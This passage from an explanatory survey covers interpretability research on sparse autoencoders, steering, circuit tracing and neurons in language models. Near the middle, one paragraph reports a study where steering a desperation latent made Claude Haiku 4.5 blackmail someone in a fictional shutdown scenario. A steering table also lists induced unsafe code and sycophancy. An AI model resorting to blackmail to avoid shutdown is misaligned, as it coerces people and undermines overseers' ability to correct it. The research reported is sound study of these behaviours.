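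Ablation sets the latent to c = 0. This subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation, so it changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive. Adding a multiple of the decoder direction, x′ = x + αdᵢ, shifts the activation by the same amount on every token. If a latent has the values 0 and 2 on two tokens, fixing it at 5 adds 5dᵢ to the first activation and 3dᵢ to the second, while setting α = 5 adds 5dᵢ to both.

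Researchers can also choose a negative c, which the encoder could never produce, to push the activation in the opposite direction. Whatever the choice of c, running the encoder on x′ would usually give the latent a value other than c, and would change the values of other latents too, because encoder rows differ from decoder directions.

### What a successful intervention proves

If adding a latent's direction makes a model talk about bridges, the direction can influence the output. But the model may not use the latent this way on ordinary text, where the latent's value is much lower or zero.

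The label may also be wrong. Suppose the model's feature for bridges lies at 60 degrees to the latent's direction. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so moving the activation 10 units along the latent's direction also moves it 5 units along the feature, which may be enough to produce text about bridges. A latent for San Francisco landmarks could therefore pass a test meant to identify a latent for bridges.

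Ablation on ordinary text is better evidence that the model relies on a latent, because it removes only what was already there. But when ablation has no effect, the model may still use the latent, since another latent with an overlapping direction can supply the same information. Both tests also need a comparison with other latents, because almost any large change to an activation will alter the output.

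### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's team fixed latents at multiples of their highest observed value. They did this at every token, including those in the user's question, and added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to its output.

| Latent | Multiple of highest value | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Describes itself as the bridge |
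| Transport infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Code errors | 3 | Invents an error message for correct code |
| Code errors | −5 | Gives the output that faulty code would have without the fault |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Writes code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Praises a user extravagantly for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
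| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternates between racist text and condemning itself for it |

The team labelled these latents using only inputs that activate them, then intervened where the latents were mostly inactive. The match between label and effect is therefore evidence that the labels are right, though the team selected the examples.

The researchers usually had to set a latent outside its normal range to get interesting effects. They suspected that this was because related latents normally rise together, so a single latent has to be very strong to have the effect of the whole group. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum. Values around 100 times the maximum, positive or negative, typically made Sonnet produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

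The team also compared latents with directions found by a simpler method. For each of seven concepts, they took one or two texts with the concept and one or two without it, and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. The resulting direction steered Sonnet about as well as the latent in two cases and failed to steer it usefully in the other five. However, the team had picked concepts whose latents were already known to work. They noted that the simpler directions might do as well or better with more examples, and left a rigorous comparison to later work.

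### Ablating the steps of an inference

The same study used ablation to look for latents that Sonnet's output depends on for an ordinary prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", where the correct continuation is "Sacramento". The team ablated each active latent in turn and measured how much the probability of "Sacramento" fell relative to that of "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps in the inference.

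These latents would have been hard to find from their activations alone. The Lakers latent ranked 70th in activation strength across the prompt, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. The researchers then asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as expected if Sonnet uses them to work out the state.

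Ablation requires a separate run for every latent at every token. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, uses the gradient g, which measures how sensitive the difference between the two answers' scores is to small changes in the activation:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

One backward pass through the model gives this number for every latent. On the two prompts the team checked in full, attributions correlated with the effects of ablation at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation strength. The team called the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method mainly found latents tied to the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

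### Side effects in the social-bias study

In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed relatively little for any of the latents at strengths between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range. The steering that made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge used a strength of 10, which is beyond that range.

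Within the safe range, some effects matched the labels. Strengthening a latent for anti-abortion views made Sonnet choose anti-abortion answers much more often, and strengthening one for left-wing ideologies made it choose them less often. Applying a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" at a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

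Other effects would have been hard to predict. When the researchers raised a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, measured gender bias rose by 10% and measured age bias by 13%, although the latent doesn't necessarily activate on text about age bias. The anti-abortion latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for concerns about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

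A label such as "gender bias awareness" describes the topic of the texts that activate the latent, but not whether the latent will make the model more or less biased. In the earlier study, the same latent made Sonnet both repeat a stereotype, by preferring "she" for a nurse, and draw attention to it, by explaining that nursing had historically been a female profession.

The researchers concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and sampled ten answers to each, so small effects are uncertain. In a limited comparison on the two political topics, carefully worded prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering.

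### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with prompts and other methods on a much larger scale. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for the latents in Gemma Scope, Google's open dictionaries for those models, so each concept had a matching latent.

The task was to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

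score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This penalises steering that makes the model mention the concept constantly but ignore the question. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

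| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| A prompt written by another model | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to both detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |
| Steering vector trained on examples | 0.026 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents. The difference between averages, which needs only a small set of labelled examples, also beat them. But the latents did better than linear probes and some other methods trained on labelled examples, so the result is less one-sided than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", might suggest.

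The researchers acknowledged that the labels were partly to blame, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They then chose the latent that best detected each concept in labelled examples. The detection score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This suggests that a latent can detect a concept well and still be poor at producing it.

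### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. They distinguished input latents, which track the text given to the model, from output latents, which influence the text it generates.

Their test starts from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favours when multiplied by the model's output weights. They run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

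P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is the increase in P over an ordinary run. It takes little computation and requires no examples of the concept.

One latent in layer 8 activated strongly on the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Turning it up made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 favoured forms of the word "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Input latents were common in the first half of the model and output latents in the last third, and few latents scored highly on both measures.

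Arad and colleagues then ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

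The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of that gain was present before the team selected any latents. Selecting latents raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with the team's own repeat of the experiment. The selection also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, while the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

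The output score did less well in a later test by Liu and colleagues, who compared methods of selecting latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They averaged the steering score over stricter and looser selections. Selecting with their labels for both input and output did 23.2% better than not selecting and 30.5% better than selecting by output score. These figures imply that selecting by output score was about 6% worse than not selecting on this layer.

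Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with topic tags that people had attached to posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They matched each tag to latents that are active on posts with the tag and inactive on others, then discarded latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's result on AxBench but trailed prompting. They note that prompting has an advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions.

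This is good evidence that poor labels had held the latents back. But the method needs labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were meant to make unnecessary, and it tests only concepts for which a well-matched latent exists. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) showed that, even with labelled data, ranking latents by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour does not always pick out the ones that steer it best.

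### Circuit tracing

The output score measures only a latent's final effect. Circuit tracing maps the steps in between, showing how latents in earlier layers influence those in later ones on a particular prompt. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The method uses transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the input of the MLP in its own layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. If hˡ is the input to the MLP in layer l, the transcoder computes

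fˡ = ReLU(W_eˡ hˡ + b_eˡ)

ŷˡ = W_d¹ˡ f¹ + W_d²ˡ f² + … + W_dˡˡ fˡ + b_dˡ

Here ŷˡ is the predicted output of that MLP, and each matrix W_dᵏˡ holds the directions that latents in layer k write to layer l. Like a crosscoder, this transcoder can use a single latent to represent a feature that spans several layers.

Tracing a prompt involves four steps:

1. Researchers replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
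2. They add the prediction errors back, so that on this prompt the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They estimate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the scores of the possible next tokens, and keep only the most important links. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They change some of the latents in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

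Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents trained on GPT-2 small. Without the errors added back, the replacement model picked the same next token as GPT-2 only 59% of the time, which the paper describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. Matching GPT-2's output therefore depends heavily on the errors, which appear in the graph as separate nodes with no explanation of their contents.

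The Goodfire team traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. Previous research had found MLP neurons that make later years more likely and earlier years less likely, so the team knew roughly what the graph should contain. Most of the important latents connected the last digits of "1711" to the final token, as expected, and several made larger numbers more likely.

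Many of these latents did not really compare the two years. One in layer 8 favoured completions above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The texts that activated a latent often suggested a role that did not match its measured effect on the predictions.

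The researchers selected latents from a single prompt, and suggested that averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner result. They also didn't carry out the fourth step, so they showed that the graph resembles the known mechanism but not that GPT-2 depends on these latents. Because transcoders replace only the MLPs, the graph can show that an attention head moved information from one token to another, but not why.

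### Which latent will steer?

Links between transcoder latents can also help researchers choose which latent to change. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary Anthropic report from May, describes a case that includes the intervention Goodfire's study lacked.

In one experiment, a model was asked for the color of grass in one word. Two latents in similar middle layers were active on the same token. Both also responded to "green" in other texts and made green-related tokens more likely, so their labels would be much the same. But suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

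The latent that changed the answer was linked to later latents for naming colors, including one that makes the model output "green". The other was linked mostly to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colors in computer code. Goel and colleagues therefore predicted that the second latent would matter for a different question. When they prompted the model for the hex value of green, suppressing that latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

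They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the team scored the position of the right one from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given the texts that activate each latent and the tokens it makes more likely, the average was 0.446. Adding the links to later latents improved it to 0.355. In a group of five, this moves the right latent from an average place of about 2.8 to about 2.4. Ten groups is a small sample, and even with the links, Claude did not reliably rank the right latent first.

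The team also applied the method to latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these latents in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one candidate latent had links that suggested acting out of desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made Haiku resort to blackmail when the researchers added its direction. This shows that adding the direction can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show that Haiku would behave this way without the intervention.

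### Latents that predict errors

A latent that is active mostly when a model gives wrong answers may not cause them. For example, it might respond to difficult questions or track the model's uncertainty. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether such latents cause the errors, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

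Their main measure was the margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the strongest wrong one. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. A latent with value a and decoder direction d contributes directly to the margin by roughly

a d · (u_correct − u_wrong)

where the two vectors u are the output weights for the answers' letters. If d is at right angles to the difference between them, the latent can predict errors perfectly without directly favouring either answer.

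Simple classifiers that used the latents' values at the end of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But many latents responded to superficial details, such as the wording of the prompt or whether the correct answer was labelled A. To identify these latents, the team varied the wording and the order of the answers. Of the 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this filter and several others, and the team narrowed these down to 55 to intervene on.

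They set each latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen active latents. The results for interventions on the tokens of the question and the answer options were:

| Latents | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |

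Changing the selected latents corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, more than three times the rate for random latents (0.058%). It also moved the margin more, by an average of 0.187 compared with 0.146. So the selected latents have some influence on the model's choice of answer. But changing them also made as many right answers wrong, and the direction of a latent's effect could change when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers. At the last token of the prompt, the selected latents moved the margin less than random ones.

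Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that uses latents to detect false statements. Changing a HalluSAE latent at the last token moved the margin by an average of 1.76, more than ten times as far as changing one of the selected latents, but did not correct detectably more answers. About 95% of the HalluSAE latents failed the filter for superficial details. The experiments changed only one latent at a time, so changing several together might correct errors that no single latent can.

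## Whether the learned directions belong to the model

Changing a latent can alter a model's output even if the latent's direction only approximates one of the model's features or blends several. If a dictionary listed the model's own features, the list should stay much the same when researchers change only the autoencoder's training setup, such as the number of latents or the random initialization. Several groups have varied these and checked whether the autoencoders learned the same latents.

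### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that one latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. For example, a single latent for base64 text became three separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If splitting were the only difference, dictionaries of all sizes would describe the same features at different levels of detail.

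In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autoencoder's latents form a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They used eight autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from one to another.

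One study matched each latent in the larger of two sparse autoencoders to the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. When the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the latent to the smaller autoencoder usually lowered its reconstruction error, so the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. When the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually raised the error, because the autoencoder then reconstructed the same information twice.

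Small dictionaries miss some features altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match there had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller autoencoder and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

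Large dictionaries have a different problem. Some of their latents resembled several latents of a smaller dictionary at once, like the "red square" latent that Apollo's researchers had imagined. To see how far latents break down into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It rebuilt each one using an average of four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

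The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they leave out much of what makes each latent distinct. The result also doesn't prove that the model lacks a feature for Einstein. Such a feature might lie close to those for scientists and Germans because later layers treat all three similarly. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

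Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, suggest why latents might be compounds. In their account, a network stores each item together with its role. It represents the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of three terms, "2 in first place", "1 in second place" and "7 in third place". Each term combines a vector for the number with a vector for the place. Their small test networks handled 20 numbers in six places. A dictionary with a separate direction for every pair would need 120 latents, while the underlying rule needs only 26 vectors, one for each number and each place.

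They report that sparse autoencoders built directly from this rule perform about as well as trained ones. If they are right, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without revealing the simpler structure that generates them. But their evidence from large language models is narrow. It comes from sentences with one fixed pattern ("the actor will see the chef"), and they specified the roles by hand.

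### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that after narrower latents appear, the broad latent often stops activating on some inputs it should detect, and that the sparsity penalty causes this. Without this failure, splitting would cause little trouble.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and the word "short" by a direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. Because "short" starts with S, c never occurs without p. The activation is p + c for "short" and p for other words that start with S.

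A dictionary with the true directions, p and c, rebuilds both activations perfectly. So does a dictionary with p and (p + c)/√2, a direction of length 1 halfway between the two. The second dictionary can rebuild p + c with a single latent at a value of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalties differ:

| Activation | True directions | p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
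| Total | 3 | 2.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the wrong dictionary. An ordinary encoder can produce its codes. The row p − c gives the first latent a value of 1 on p and 0 on p + c, and the row √2c gives the second latent values of 0 and 1.41. Counting active latents instead of summing their values makes the wrong dictionary's advantage larger, with a total of 2 against 3 for the correct one.

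In the second dictionary, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short" because the latent for "short" has absorbed the general feature. Someone who reads only the texts that activate the "starts with S" latent will miss this, because they all contain a word that starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a rarer feature could occur only with the most common one, the autoencoder learned a mixed direction for the rarer feature, and the latent for the common feature stopped activating when both were present. The other two features were unaffected.

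The same thing happens in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its cosine similarity with a probe for the initial S is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on that token is about five times the main latent's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

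When the team asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating this latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using a general "starts with S" direction, which the dictionary had split between a letter latent and a word latent. This is unusually direct evidence that a dictionary and a model can divide the same information differently.

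Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known. Nobody has comparably reliable labels for concepts such as deception, so a gap in a latent's coverage would be much harder to notice there.

### Different random seeds

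An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with similarities of at least 0.7.

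Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained with different random seeds on an MLP of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained for Pythia, each with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared latents were easier to label on average, but many unshared latents were also clear. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in a detection test. The latent paired with it from the other seed had a similarity to it of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A single training run therefore misses directions that a person would find meaningful.

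The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew. This counts against the explanation that the model has far more features than a dictionary can hold and that each run finds a different selection, because larger dictionaries should then overlap more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the space of activations, not a list of features the model uses. Some of the disagreement between runs may come from insufficient training, since the overlap rose as training went on. They found no sign of absorption in these MLP autoencoders, although the usual test for it was designed mainly for the residual stream.

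Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small, including one by Braun and colleagues, had used the L1 penalty and found that over 90% of latents were shared. TopK autoencoders reconstruct activations better, so a more accurate dictionary can be less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may make dictionaries for neighbouring layers look more alike.

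*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, for Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction after training on 25 million activations was already very close to that after the full 500 million. But only 2% of latents after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million, met a strict standard for one-to-one matching with latents from the full run. Automated scores for the latents' labels were sometimes higher with less data. So low reconstruction error and readable labels do not show that training has settled on particular directions.

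The study also includes a theorem that more data makes two runs agree, provided that a single set of directions minimises the loss and training finds that set. Paulo and Belrose suspect that training does not find it, because the loss has many local minima, where no small change to the weights can reduce it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less damaging. The researchers estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder, across several models, layers and autoencoder designs. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

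However, groups of the unstable latents covered the same low-dimensional regions in each run, even though the individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. For example, one run might describe a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each direction is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, but both pairs span the same plane. In an artificial example with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that autoencoders can find the right plane every time and still learn different directions inside it. In such a region, the dictionary captures something real about the activations, but there is no special reason to treat any single latent as the model's unit.

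### Other models and random models

Agreement between separately trained language models would be a different kind of evidence. Bricken and colleagues thought that the similar latents in different models "suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models", though they took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues later found that the spaces spanned by latents are similar even in different language models.

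This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one network. But models that learn from similar text may have similar latents because the structure is in the text. Apollo had the same concern about squared error. A transformer with random weights is a control because it processes the same text but has learned nothing from it.

The 2025 study that ran this control was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its current title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, emphasizes the scores. A random transformer can score well because it still starts each token from its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "nature", and a judge model given the label "the word 'nature'" will predict the latent's activations almost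 perfectly. The score accurately measures whether the latent has a describable pattern, but it doesn't measure whether the model learned that pattern.

Anthropic's earlier experiment with shuffled weights seemed to show the opposite, because the team could tell the shuffled model's latents apart from the trained model's richer ones. The two results are compatible if a simple word detector gets as high an automated score as a latent for an abstract idea.

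The random-transformer control does not weaken the evidence from latents' effects. For example, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent activates on the same kind of text that it makes more likely. There is no reason to expect this match in a random transformer, because the weights that turn its activations into predictions have no connection with the text.

### The case for neurons

Researchers took up learned dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, which have the advantage of being part of the model, so they don't depend on a dictionary size and can be found without training. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents for tracing how a model reaches an output.

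The argument reached a wide audience in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay by Nick Cammarata. Cammarata had co-written some of the early work on polysemantic neurons and now thinks researchers misread it. In a famous example from the vision model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing cars there to recover later. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

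Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for these neurons, and that most apparent mixtures come from gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily think its inputs had nothing in common.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it, as in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example. There, representing two features gave a lower loss than representing one. This result depends on the kind of loss used to train language models. With squared error, which autoencoders use, the two options can have equal loss.

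That calculation supports Cammarata's explanation of what causes polysemanticity, but not Cammarata's claim about how rare it is. Bricken and colleagues concluded from it that language models will generally represent more features with polysemantic neurons rather than fewer features with monosemantic ones.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in most current models can take positive or negative values, so the audits treat each neuron as having a positive and a negative pole. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

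Newer models and better tools explain part of this difference, and the choice of activations may explain some of it too. The 2023 rating used examples from the whole activation range, while the newer work concentrates on strong activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

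### How many neurons matter

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

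AI agents then investigated individual neurons and described them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time, though this is little evidence about how it would handle near misses. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the simulated values into the model. This reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only the damage the test could reverse.

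The team also grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were truly polysemantic. One, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. It pointed out that Goodfire had left alone an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

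They also measured how many neurons other models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many for each token, even if each neuron had a clear meaning. Sparsity in this sense makes neurons easier to study one at a time, but it doesn't give a short account of what a large model is doing.

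A second reply concerned the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody has yet seen. But the results so far describe how neurons behave on familiar kinds of text, where a role as rare as the Colorado neuron's second one hardly affects the figures.

### What a neuron adds to the output

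*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines polysemanticity through neurons' outputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever activates it, so unrelated inputs can have similar effects. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the name "John" more likely both when the model is asked about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel.

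They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only cases where both concepts appear together, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Even with readable neurons, researchers would still have to work out which ones act together.

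### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), by a researcher in the same fellowship and one at Anthropic, found that many learned latents are close copies of neurons. The study searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose encoder row and decoder direction both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these latents made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size. They accounted for 58–83% of all latent activations because they are active much more often than other latents.

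They also trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Latents in each dictionary | Latents that recur with the other seed | Recurring latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents. The largest dictionary has 22,000 of them, which Shabalin and Piotrowski note is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. But only about half of those latents match a neuron, so the two sets are not the same.

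The latents that match neurons also seem to account for most of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP. The researchers compared how the outputs of the two change when the input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that match neurons scored the same by themselves, while the others scored only about 0.05. In the TopK transcoders, many of the other latents had hardly moved from their random starting directions, although this was not true of a JumpReLU transcoder.

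Some published findings about latents turn out to also involve neurons. Anthropic found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line of text the model is. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such latents closely followed a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, the only latents with strong effects on addition were those that copy known arithmetic neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

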